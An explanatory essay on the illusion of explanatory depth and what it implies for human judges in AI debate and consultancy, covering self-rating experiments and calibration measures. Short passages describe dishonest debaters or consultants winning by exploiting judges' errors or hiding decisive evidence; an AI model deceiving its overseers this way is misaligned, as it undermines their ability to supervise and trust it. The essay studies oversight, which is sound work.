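# The illusion of explanatory depth and debate judges' overconfidence in their own understanding

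## What is the illusion of explanatory depth, and why does it matter for judging debates?

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to overestimate how well they could explain how something works. The overestimate becomes apparent when they try. A toilet is a good example, because nearly everybody uses one but few people have studied the inside of the tank.

Suppose someone thinks she knows how a toilet flushes, and a friend asks her to explain it. She says that pressing the handle opens a valve at the bottom of the tank, the water runs into the bowl and carries everything off, and then the tank fills again. But the tank keeps emptying after she lets go of the handle, and although she has pressed it thousands of times, she has no idea what keeps the valve open. (In the common North American design, the valve is a buoyant flap. The handle lifts it off the outlet, and it floats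 until the water level has fallen, then drops back.) It is even harder to explain why the bowl empties when water is flowing into it. She might say that the water pushes everything down, but the same water poured in slowly from a bucket trickles away over the bend in the pipe without flushing anything. The bowl flushes only when a rush of water fills the S-shaped pipe behind it. The full pipe then acts as a siphon, drawing out the contents until air gets in.

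Her first account contained no false statements, but she overestimated how much more she could have explained. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this mistake the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, after running experiments on it. *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (Waytz, 2017) recounts that people in these experiments rated their understanding of devices lower after trying to explain them. Self-rated understanding is the score a person gives herself in such a study, usually from 1 to 7.

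The illusion is narrower than general overconfidence. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, note that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately than their understanding of how things work. One possible reason is that "How does this work?" can also mean "How do I use this?", which is easier to answer. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker asks how it works and wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio. Similarly, people who can easily say how to flush a toilet may take that ease as a sign that they could explain its mechanism.

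### Debate and consultancy

Much AI training depends on people judging what a system produces, but some outputs are too hard for a person to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue in front of a judge, as a way to supervise AI on questions that supervisors cannot answer alone. Both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Training rewards each debater for winning, and one debater's win is the other's loss. The judge is less capable than the debaters and may be a person or an AI model.

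The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater who hides a flaw in its answer should expect its opponent to point the flaw out, and honesty becomes the better strategy. Irving and colleagues treated whether it holds as an empirical question whose answer might vary by setting. They illustrated the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know anything about passports beforehand. The debaters follow a single line of objection and reply instead of listing every consideration about beaches and temperatures. If both are strong players, how that line ends is evidence of how the others would have ended.

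Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows more exactly how a weak judge could settle a hard question. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100 (there are 25). She must also give a count for each half of the range, and she gives 15 for the numbers up to 50 and 11 for the rest. Bob says that the upper count is wrong, so Alice has to split that range too. Bob again picks the half with the error, and after a few more rounds Alice is left claiming that 91 is prime. The judge checks this claim and finds that 7 × 13 = 91, so Alice loses.

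The judge had to add and to check one number at the end, without counting the primes herself. She also had to understand why, at every split, a wrong total means that at least one of the halves is wrong. If she didn't understand this, she couldn't infer anything about the number of primes up to 100 from the fact that 91 is not prime.

Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this for an idealised judge, an algorithm limited to polynomial time, which means that the time its checks take grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. With optimal debaters, such a judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. By judging answers directly, the judge can settle only problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. They offered the theorem only as an analogy. One weakness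 of the analogy is that the algorithm carries out every check correctly, while a human judge may skip one and believe she has done it.

The 2019 follow-up paper *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate might work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail below it, though it presents the threshold as an intuition. A strong enough judge could follow arguments she could not have produced, and so reach answers beyond her unaided ability. A weak one might reward arguments that play to her biases, and debate would then make matters worse. Researchers now call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

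(The word "debate" has another use in AI research, for methods in which several models discuss a question and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) separates those from the judge-mediated kind, which is the only kind at issue here.)

To test whether having an opponent helps the judge, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser tries to convince the judge of one answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, for an experiment on questions about science-fiction stories that the experts had read and the judge had not. The consultant had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. As in their debates, the judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. The consultant could write twice as much per turn as a single debater, so the limit on text per round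 was the same in both conditions. The researchers meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people's ratings of a model's outputs become its reward. A consultant defending a wrong answer can leave out the decisive passage, and the judge has to think to ask for it, whereas in a debate the opponent has every reason to quote it.

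Researchers still use both debate and consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it.

### What a judge can be wrong about

That kind of accuracy concerns the verdict, but a judge can also be wrong about how the subject works, what a debater argued, or why one step of the argument supports the next. A judge can make one of these errors without the others more easily than one might expect, as the example of the toilet shows.

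Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a bucketful of water, poured slowly into a toilet bowl, will flush it. The honest debater says no, because water poured slowly doesn't fill the pipe, so the siphon never starts. The dishonest debater says yes.

One judge votes for the honest debater because she took the argument to be that slow water lacks the force to push the waste round the bend. Her verdict is correct, but she has misunderstood the argument and still doesn't know how a flush works. For example, she couldn't use her version to explain why a flush ends with a gurgle, whereas the honest debater's explanation covers it, because the gurgle happens when air enters the siphon.

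Another judge follows the whole argument and votes the wrong way. The dishonest debater told her that the pipe is so narrow that even a trickle fills it, and that a full pipe acts as a siphon. She could repeat this accurately, and the conclusion does follow. The claim about the pipe's width is false, but the pipe is hidden inside the porcelain and the honest debater forgot to contest the point.

A plumber who knows all about siphons might skim the transcript, mix up who argued what, and still vote correctly by relying entirely on his own knowledge.

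A person can be overconfident about each of these things, and each has its own term. Strictly speaking, the illusion of explanatory depth concerns the subject. For arguments and explanations that come from someone else, psychologists use the term metacomprehension, which means a reader's or listener's judgment of how well they have understood a text or talk. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes learners who overestimate how much they have understood from an explanation. A judge's verdict confidence is how sure she is that the answer she chose is correct.

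Of the three, the judge's grasp of the argument seems the most important for her to assess correctly in a debate. She is assumed to know little about the subject, which is why she needs debaters. Both her verdict and her decision to stop listening depend on how she understands their arguments. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score, which gave her a reason to end the debate once she expected to learn little more. A judge who wrongly believes that she has followed the argument will end the debate too soon and won't ask the question that would have exposed the gap. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates that judges had got wrong and found that in 38% of them the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. This error category does not show whether those judges felt that they had missed something.

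An illusion about zips and lavatories might not carry over to judging debates. The judge has the transcript in front of her and need not explain anything from memory. An argument of a few hundred words also has an end, whereas one can always ask a further question about a mechanism, and the opponent is there to point out the weak step. But an argument resembles a mechanism in the respect that matters most here, because it consists of parts that act on one another. A reader can recognise every part without being able to say why any of them supports the next, just as the woman with the lavatory recognised the handle, the tank and the bowl.

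### Scoring a judge's confidence

Debate researchers mostly measure verdict confidence, and two of its properties are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. A perfectly calibrated judge is right in 70% of the cases where she says she is 70% confident. Resolution is how well confidence separates a person's correct answers from the wrong ones, however high or low that confidence is overall. In the invented example below, three judges each decide 20 debates and get 14 right.

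| Judge | Stated confidence and results | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 70% on all 20 debates (14 right) | 0.21 | 0 |
| Ben | 90% on 10 debates (9 right), 50% on 10 (5 right) | 0.17 | 0 |
| Cleo | 100% on 10 debates (9 right), 80% on 10 (5 right) | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Ada is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because she is equally confident in her right and wrong answers. Ben is well calibrated and also has resolution. Cleo is overconfident, with an average confidence of 90% and only 70% of her answers correct, but her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones exactly as well as Ben's does.

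The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a judge who says 50% every time scores 0.25. For Cleo:

(9 × 0² + 1 × 1² + 5 × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8²) / 20 = 4.4 / 20 = 0.22

Expected calibration error groups the verdicts by stated confidence (Michael and colleagues used bins ten percentage points wide), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the verdicts. For Cleo again:

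(10/20) × |1.00 − 0.90| + (10/20) × |0.80 − 0.50| = 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20

The Brier score mixes the two properties. In this example, it equals exactly 0.21, which depends only on the 70% accuracy, minus a resolution term, plus a miscalibration term. Both terms are zero for Ada. Ben's resolution term is 0.04 and his miscalibration term is zero, while Cleo's terms are 0.04 and 0.05. Ben therefore has a lower score than Ada although neither has any calibration error, so a lower Brier score need not mean better calibration. Both *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) treat lower Brier scores as a sign of better calibration. That may well be true of their judges, but the score alone can't establish it.

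Resolution also lets a supervisor discard the verdicts that the judge was unsure of, which is useful when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* examines this option. Cleo is overconfident, but keeping only the verdicts she called certain still raises accuracy from 70% to 90%. This doesn't work with Ada, because her confidence doesn't help separate her right verdicts from her wrong ones.

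None of these measures tests whether the judge understood the argument. Researchers can compare a judge's stated probability with the right answer, but they can't check her self-rating of 5 out of 7 until somebody tests what she understood. The judge who voted correctly because of the "force" of the water would look fine on every measure in the table. Do debate judges think they have followed arguments that they haven't? If a judge has to restate an argument in her own words before she votes, including how each step supports the next, does that reveal the gap, as the friend's questions did with the lavatory?

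## How was the illusion shown, and how large is it?

Like the friend in the conversation about the toilet, Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood something, had them explain it, and then asked again. Their 2002 paper, *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, reports twelve studies. Studies 1 to 6 demonstrate the basic effect, 7 to 10 compare explanations with other kinds of knowledge, and 11 and 12 examine where people's initial confidence comes from.

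### The procedure

Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes how participants first learned to use a seven-point scale. Using a crossbow as the example, the training showed them what explanations worth a 1, a 4 and a 7 would look like. So they knew before rating anything that a 7 required much more than being able to fire a crossbow.

They then rated their understanding of 48 items, including zips and can openers, and wrote explanations of four of them, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*. The instructions that Wilson uses in her own version ask for every step from first to last, and for how each step causes the next. That is a demanding request. Someone explaining a zip might write that the slider pushes two rows of teeth together and the teeth lock. But you can't pull locked teeth apart by tugging at the sides, so how did the slider get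 them together? (Each tooth has a bump on one face and a hollow on the other. The slider brings the rows together at an angle, which lets each bump slip into the hollow of a tooth opposite.)

After explaining an item, participants rated their understanding of it again. They then tried to answer a diagnostic question, which they could get right only if they understood the mechanism. For a toilet, the question might be whether slowly pouring a bucketful of water into the bowl will flush it. Participants rated their understanding once more, read an expert's explanation, and gave a final rating.

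At these later stages, people can notice errors that they missed when writing their explanation. Someone who believes that the water just pushes everything down the pipe can write this out fluently, see nothing wrong and keep her rating. The question about the bucket might make her hesitate, and the expert's account of the siphon would contradict her belief.

However, Wilson notes that researchers usually measure the illusion by comparing people's first rating of their understanding with the one they give straight after explaining. For example, in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, a later study of whether power affects the illusion, participants rated 19 items, explained three, and rated those three again. The usual measure therefore includes only the gaps people notice without help.

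### Facts, recipes and film plots

People rated their understanding lower after explaining the devices, but this alone wouldn't show that explanations are special. People might be overconfident about everything, or they might become more modest whenever somebody tests them.

To test whether people are equally overconfident about everything, Rozenblit and Keil also asked about facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of films. Ratings for these topics fell much less than ratings for devices. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, summarise the 2002 results as showing no illusion for procedures and a much smaller one for facts and narratives.

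According to Wilson, people's first ratings were about as high for these other kinds of knowledge as for explanations. If people had started out much more confident about zips than about films, the larger fall for zips could have come from the higher starting point, because a rating of 6 has more room to fall than a rating of 4.

The comparison makes general overconfidence an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show which feature of explanations causes the illusion. Someone trying to name the capital of Peru can tell whether a name comes to mind and has probably had to recall capitals before, but may never have explained how a zip works. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives making an international phone call as another example where people's estimates are more accurate, and there too the task is familiar and failure is obvious.

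A debate transcript contains more than one of these kinds of knowledge. The record of who spoke first, what the other debater replied and which passage each quoted is a narrative, and a judge may be quite good at telling whether she has followed it. The explanation of why the quoted passage supports the answer is more like a mechanism. If the 2002 results carry over to arguments, a judge who correctly believes she remembers the whole exchange could still be wrong to think she understands it.

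### Where the confidence comes from

Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion to be strongest for things whose mechanisms are visible. They argue that people mistake being able to see how the parts work for knowing how they work. Someone looking at a bicycle can trace the connection from the pedals to the chain to the back wheel and work out what drives what. Because she has always been able to do this when she needed to, she thinks she already knows what she was in fact working out by looking.

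They also pointed out that explanations, unlike films and recipes, have no clear end point. An explanation of a toilet can stop at the valve, continue to the siphon, or go on to why a siphon can carry water over a bend higher than the water in the bowl. A person therefore has no clear standard for how much she should be able to explain. When she asks herself whether she understands toilets, she can think of a short explanation, find it satisfactory, and never learn that she couldn't have explained any further.

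People also get little practice at explaining how things work. Lawson (2006), in *The science of cycology*, suggests that we may only rarely try to give explanations or check whether our fragments of understanding fit together. People who often lose the thread when retelling films learn that they are bad at it, but few people have failed to explain a can opener often enough to learn that they can't do it well. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a confusion between using a device and understanding it. This could add to the problem, because each successful use would seem to confirm that the user understands the device.

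A more recent account is that people may feel they understand something because somebody else does. For example, nearly everybody knows that humans need oxygen, but few can explain why, and those who can't may still feel that they know. Wilson describes an experiment by Sloman and Rabb (2016), who told participants about made-up phenomena. Participants rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easily accessible to them, even though they had learned nothing about how it worked.

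More than one of these accounts may be true of the same device. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, also argues that shallow understanding works well enough for most purposes. People have a rough framework of expectations, work out more detailed explanations on the spot, and rely on others who know more. A debate judge is also supposed to work this way, relying on the debaters for the details.

### Drawing a bicycle

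A fall in ratings shows that people changed their minds about how much they understood, but it doesn't measure their actual understanding. Lawson tested understanding by giving people a sketch of a bicycle with several parts missing and asking them to draw in the pedals, the chain and the rest of the frame. Lawson also asked them to choose the correct picture out of four for each part, in case they knew the answer but couldn't draw it. They rated their knowledge of how bicycles work on a seven-point scale before and after.

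Lawson counted only mistakes that would have seriously impaired the bicycle. One common mistake was drawing the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Some people drew a frame that joined the front wheel to the back one, which would make steering impossible.

| Group | People | At least one drawing error | At least one multiple-choice error | Self-rating before and after |
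|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% | 4.6, then 4.5 |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% | 4.2, then 4.0 |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% | 5.4, then 5.6 |

Of the 193 non-experts in Lawson's experiments, who rarely or never cycled, 97% had learned to ride a bicycle and 45% owned one. Error rates were almost as high in the multiple-choice task as in the drawing task, so poor drawing can't explain most of the mistakes. Telling people beforehand to think about what the chain and pedals do didn't help. That group did worse, which Lawson attributes largely to its higher proportion of women, who made more errors than men in all three groups.

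In another experiment, 58 non-experts could look at a real bicycle while they filled in the sheet. Only 16% made drawing errors and 12% made multiple-choice errors, about the same as the experts. This fits the idea that people rely on seeing the parts. It is also mildly encouraging for debate, because a judge with a transcript can check it just as these people could check the bicycle, provided she realises when she needs to.

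Lawson's self-ratings give the illusion only mixed support, although later authors, including Wilson, cite the study as confirming it. Many people who rated themselves above the middle of the scale couldn't say where the chain goes. Some participants noticed that they had overestimated their knowledge, and one wrote afterwards, "I thought I knew more about the workings than I actually did". But after drawing an unrideable bicycle, or sitting in a group where many others had, non-experts lowered their ratings by an average of only 0.1 and 0.2 points, and neither fall was statistically significant.

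One reason for this may be that most people in the first group got the bicycle right and had no reason to lower their ratings. Another is that nobody told them whether their drawings were correct. A drawing in which the chain runs round both wheels is wrong, but nothing looks missing. People writing an explanation are much more likely to notice a step they can't explain than one they have explained wrongly. The judge who thought the honest debater's argument was about the force of the water would have the same trouble, because she could write out her mistaken version in full without hesitating.

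Still, people who rated their knowledge higher tended to make fewer errors. Among the first group of non-experts, the correlation between first rating and errors was −0.43. The ratings therefore had some resolution, a term that also applies to a judge's confidence, even though many of them were too high.

*Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, an international survey, also tests people's knowledge by multiple choice. Over 70% of respondents said they could explain climate change, but only 41% picked out the correct account. Over 70% also said they could explain healthy nutrition, and at least 63% chose correctly. Recognising a correct explanation is normally easier than producing one, so these figures probably understate the gap. They also suggest that the size of the gap depends a great deal on the subject.

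### How far do the ratings fall?

Wilson gives effect sizes from an experiment she and Marsh published in 2023, in which 51 people explained five devices. The measure is Cohen's *d*, here roughly the average fall in ratings divided by the standard deviation of people's individual changes. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Device | Fall in self-rated understanding (Cohen's *d*) |
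|---|---|
| Car ignition system | 0.83 |
| Zip | 0.67 |
| Piano keys | 0.65 |
| Can opener | 0.37 |

For the fifth device, the fall was not significant. So in the same experiment, with the same people, the effect was large for one device, small to medium for another and undetectable for a third. The average effect therefore depends heavily on which devices the researcher chose.

It is easier to see what such numbers amount to in points on the scale. In the first experiment of Wilson's later manuscript, 69 students rated twelve household devices, including a toaster, a lock and a ballpoint pen, and explained six of them. Across all twelve, their average rating went from 4.12 to 3.40. For the six that they explained, her averages imply a fall of a little over half a point. (The six that they didn't explain fell further, for reasons that are not obvious.)

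The students started just above the middle of the scale, which means they claimed only a partial understanding, and ended somewhat below the middle. People often describe the effect more dramatically, as somebody being sure that she understands zips and then discovering that she knows nothing about them. Some students will have had that experience, but it can't have been typical, because ratings fell by an average of only half a point.

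The fall in ratings can be small even when the original overestimate was large. Suppose a person's explanation of a lock deserves a 2, and she rates her understanding at 4 beforehand and 3.5 afterwards. Her rating falls by half a point, but she overestimated by 2 points at first and still overestimates by 1.5. To measure the overestimate, someone else has to rate the explanation. Mills and Keil asked adults to rate children's explanations. Their two studies each had 48 children from kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade, roughly five to ten years old. Children also overestimate their understanding of devices, and lower their ratings after trying to explain them.

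Wilson also looked at whose ratings fell furthest. After the students re-rated their understanding, she asked them what percentage of a complete explanation they thought they had produced. Her assistants counted the causal links in each explanation (places where one part acts on another). Students lowered their ratings more if they thought their explanations were less complete, by about 0.36 points for every ten percentage points in her first experiment and about 0.43 in her second. The number of causal links predicted the fall in the first experiment but not reliably in the second. So the fall was more consistently related to students' impressions of how well they did than to a count of what they wrote, as one would expect if people can't see all of their own mistakes.

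According to Wilson, researchers have also found the illusion in people's understanding of natural phenomena, political policies, historical and economic issues, and mental disorders, although it is smaller for mental disorders than for devices. It may not be limited to lay people. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes lay explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, but notes that on some recent views scientists may not be so different. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that philosophers of science should take this possibility seriously. Neither point establishes how large the illusion is among scientists, and Lawson's cycling experts are something of a counterexample, since they did well on the test and then raised their ratings slightly.

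### How long does the correction last?

Making people explain things would be of little lasting use if they became overconfident again as soon as they left the laboratory. In Wilson's second experiment, 133 students explained six devices and came back seven to ten days later. They then rated their understanding of the same devices again before explaining anything. Wilson discarded students' ratings for devices they admitted looking up in the meantime.

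The ratings had risen a little over the week but were still clearly lower than the initial ones (p < 0.001). The evidence for the rise is weaker, because it was significant in the statistical model that fitted the data best (p = 0.010) but not in a simpler one (p = 0.067). Ratings fell the most, and then rose the most, among the students who had thought their explanations least complete.

In the same session, the students then explained nine devices. They had explained some of these in the first session, had only rated others, and had not seen the rest before.

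| Devices explained in the second session | Average before | Average after | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained in the first session too | 3.13 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Only rated in the first session | 3.04 | 2.70 | 0.25 |
| New | 2.91 | 2.82 | 0.07 |

All these effects are small, and the fall for the new devices wasn't significant. Wilson's explanation is that the students were still modest after the first session, so they rated even new devices too low for the ratings to fall much further. This is plausible, but students might have given low ratings to the new devices, such as a humidifier and an air conditioner, anyway. The experiment can't rule this out, because everyone who rated those devices had gone through the first session. The students also knew by then that an explanation would follow, and may have rated themselves cautiously to avoid embarrassment.

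In the first experiment, students lowered their ratings more for devices they hadn't explained (about 0.9 points) than for those they had (a little over half a point). Meyers and colleagues had also reported in 2023 that ratings fall for unexplained items. Wilson takes this to be overgeneralisation, where people who find they can't explain a lock conclude that they can't explain a toaster either. The order of the tasks may have exaggerated the difference, because students re-rated each explained device straight after explaining it, but re-rated the unexplained ones only at the end, after struggling through six explanations.

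If the correction spreads like this, explaining one argument might make a debate judge less confident in next week's debates too. If she is generally overconfident, that should make her confidence more accurate on average. But if her confidence drops equally for the arguments she understood and the ones she didn't, she still can't tell which to reread.

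## What does the fall in self-ratings measure?

Researchers usually assume that people lower their ratings because explaining reveals particular gaps in their understanding. The woman with the lavatory finds that she can't say what keeps the valve open, so she rates her understanding of toilets lower. Nothing in the conversation gives her a reason to lower her rating for zips. But she might also conclude that she understands things in general less well than she thought, and lower her rating for zips too.

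Suppose a judge reads ten arguments, five sound and five flawed, and rates her understanding of each at 5.5 out of 7. She then restates all ten in her own words and rates her understanding again.

| What restating does to her | Sound arguments | Flawed arguments | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes her humbler in general | 5.5 to 4.5 | 5.5 to 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Shows her the gaps | stay at 5.5 | 5.5 to 4.5 | 0.5 |
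| Makes her doubt the wrong ones | 5.5 to 4.5 | stay at 5.5 | 0.5 |

If a judge's ratings of her own understanding fall to 4.5 for both the five sound arguments and the five flawed ones, she is humbler but no better at telling them apart. If only her ratings for the flawed arguments fall to 4.5, she has learned which to doubt. Suppose a judge asks the debaters another question about each argument she rates below 5. The first judge would ask about all ten arguments, and the second only about the five flawed ones. Studies of the illusion normally report the average fall, which in this example is twice as large for the first judge. The average fall would also be the same if the second judge had come to doubt only the sound arguments instead of the flawed ones.

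### Explaining one thing and doubting another

In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested whether self-ratings fall only for the thing explained. They ran three preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data. People recruited online in the United States and Canada rated their understanding of six things, explained one of them, and then rated all six again.

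In the first experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices: a zip, a speedometer, a piano key, a helicopter, a sewing machine and a quartz watch. The second used the same devices with 327 people and added a control group, who copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The third asked 264 people about two devices, snow, earthquakes, and the economic effects of immigration and of trade with China. The table gives the average fall in self-ratings, in points on the seven-point scale.

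| Experiment | Item explained | Items not explained | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.54 | none |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

People who had tried to explain a zip also became less sure that they understood speedometers, and in the third experiment, trying to explain devices made people less sure that they understood the weather. The size of the fall in self-ratings did not depend on how similar people thought two devices were.

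Self-ratings fell further for the unexplained items than for the explained ones in all three experiments. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining something else works better, because ratings of some items fell more when people explained them and ratings of others fell more when they didn't. The published effect sizes also exaggerate the difference. In the first experiment, the effect size is 0.20 for the explained device and 0.37 for the others, and the gap is partly due to the fact that an average over five devices varies less from person to person than a single rating does.

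Still, if explaining a topic mainly exposed gaps in people's understanding of it, their ratings of that topic should have fallen the most. On average, those ratings fell 0.17 points more than the control group's in the second experiment. In the third, they fell only 0.06 points more than those of a control group that copied out a description of a bedroom.

The control groups ended up larger than the groups that had to explain something (145 people against 119 in the third experiment), which suggests some people quit when they saw the task. If the least reflective people left, those who remained might have lowered their ratings more even without explaining anything. Meyers and colleagues reply that the effects were smaller in the third experiment, where the imbalance was greater. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between explained and unexplained items, because the same people rated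 both.

They also discuss an unpublished 2015 manuscript by Roeder and Nelson, who found that even explaining how to boil an egg could lower people's ratings of other topics. Most people can explain that quite well, so it seems unlikely that a failed explanation humbled them. But Roeder and Nelson had no control group, so some of the fall may have come from rating things twice.

Meyers and colleagues offer two accounts of how the doubt spreads. People may have separate illusions about how well they understand zips, snow and so on, and failing to explain one may make them question the rest. Or there may be no special illusion about mechanisms, only a general overconfidence that any difficult explanation reduces. The accounts differ over whether some kinds of knowledge, such as recipes, are free of overconfidence to begin with.

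### Signs that people do find particular gaps

In Wilson's first experiment, too, ratings fell further for unexplained devices than for explained ones. But it also provides some of the best evidence that people notice particular gaps in their understanding. Wilson compared each student's explanations with that student's own average and found that students lowered their ratings most for the devices they thought they had explained least completely. If the students had only become humbler in general, someone who thought they had explained a toaster well and a lock badly should have lowered both ratings equally.

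How well students explained the first six devices didn't reliably predict how far their ratings fell for the other six. This is what one would expect if people use the quality of an explanation to judge their understanding of that device in particular. However, this test was much weaker than the one for the explained devices, because Wilson could only compare one student with another. The result for perceived completeness was in the same direction and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.075). Another weakness is that students judged the completeness of their explanations after re-rating their understanding, so the two answers may express the same impression.

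Meyers and colleagues also found, in their third experiment, that people who explained speedometers then rated their understanding of speedometers higher and their understanding of everything else lower. The same happened with snow. General humility can't easily account for this pattern. Only about 20 people explained each topic, so it may be chance, but it suggests that explaining a topic can raise or lower people's confidence in their understanding of it while making them more doubtful about the others.

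### Did the question change?

A person who rates her understanding of a zip at 5 may mean that she knows what a zip is for and how to use one. After five minutes of writing about teeth and sliders, she may take the same question to be about those parts and answer 3. Both answers could be accurate, and if so, the fall doesn't show that she was wrong about how well she understood zips.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this with 83 students, who rated fifteen objects and explained two of them, a zip and a manual air pump. Some students rated how well they understood each object, as in the 2002 studies. The others rated how well they understood each object's physical workings. The more specific wording made the fall considerably smaller (*d* = 0.60). It removed the illusion for the pump and reduced it for the zip. The researchers concluded that the illusion is largely a change in what people are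 rating.

The experiments by Meyers and colleagues suggest that this doesn't fully explain the fall. In the second, they told people before both ratings that "understanding" meant being able to say how each step causes the next. First ratings for the six devices were about half a point lower than in the first experiment, where people had no such guidance, but the rating for the device people explained fell by almost the same amount in both experiments (0.36 points against 0.39). Different people took part in the two experiments, so this is only a rough comparison.

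Another possible explanation of the air pump result is that asking someone about a pump's physical workings makes her realise, before she gives any rating, that she doesn't know them. The illusion would then be real, and the more specific question would have corrected it early.

### Lower ratings without an explanation

Johnson, Murphy and Messer (2016) found in *Reflecting on explanatory ability* that such an early correction is possible. Before rating their understanding of an object, people in their experiments thought briefly about how well they could explain it step by step, without actually explaining it. This reduced overestimation almost as much as writing a full explanation and took a twentieth of the time, although it worked this well only for complex objects.

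Johnson and colleagues argue that people lowered their ratings after quickly judging how complicated the object was. Someone who thinks about a helicopter for a few seconds may realise that a great deal must happen between the pilot's stick and the blades, and lower her rating without having found anything specific she can't explain. Over nine experiments, they reported ruling out two alternatives: that people had become cautious about everything, and that they were silently working out an explanation. Meyers and colleagues suspect that much of the effect could come from giving two ratings.

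If judges lower their ratings for arguments that look complicated, restating the arguments could mislead them. An honest debater may need eight steps to show why an answer is right, while a dishonest one needs only two to make a wrong answer sound plausible. A judge who followed all eight could still end up less sure of the honest argument, as in the last row of the invented table.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz found something similar in the other half of their experiment, on what they call relational processing. They asked some students to list things similar to a zip, such as buttons, Velcro and staples, and write sentences comparing these with a zip. Other students described what a zip looks like. The researchers expected the comparisons to draw attention to how the parts relate, helping students write better explanations and keeping their later ratings up. Instead, ratings fell further after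 the comparisons (*d* = 0.45), mainly for the zip.

One of their suggestions is that comparing zips with other fasteners showed students how much there was to explain. The students may then have explained zips as well as anyone else, or better, but thought less of their explanations. They may also have found the comparisons hard and felt discouraged, or stopped after noticing that all fasteners "hold things together". Nobody scored the explanations, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these happened. But if the first suggestion is right, a student's rating could fall because she understood something better.

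A related theory is that people's first ratings are high because they are thinking abstractly. Someone who thinks of a zip as "a fastener" can overlook what she doesn't know about its parts, and explaining how it works forces her to think about them. Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla reported support for this from five experiments in 2010. Later evidence has been discouraging. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* measured how abstractly people think by having them choose between descriptions of everyday actions (is making a list "getting organized" or "writing things down"?). The correlation between abstract thinking and the fall in ratings was −0.07 among 202 people, and no stronger than 0.04 in either direction among another 242. A reanalysis in the same paper found that the earlier results gave only weak evidence for the link. Making someone think more concretely might still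 help, since the researchers measured people's habits of thought and didn't succeed in changing them.

### Other people's knowledge

The first rating might also be too high because people count what others know as their own understanding. Experiments with made-up phenomena in Sloman and Rabb's *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016) suggest this. In the first experiment, 69 people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon at 2.42 out of 7 on average when they read that scientists understood it and 1.79 when they read that scientists didn't, according to Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016).

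The second experiment, with 106 people, added phenomena that scientists understood but had to keep secret. Ratings were 1.93 when the knowledge was available, 1.77 when it was secret and 1.63 when nobody had it. So access to the explanation seems to matter. In the last experiment, a difference of 0.2 points remained after the researchers reminded 257 people that a description isn't an explanation. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, found the same tendency in China.

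If people count other people's knowledge as their own, having to explain something alone might make them stop counting it. Sloman and Rabb's experiments don't test this, because nobody had to explain anything. The differences they found are also small and near the bottom of the scale, so it isn't clear how much counting other people's knowledge contributes to a rating of 4 or 5 for a lock.

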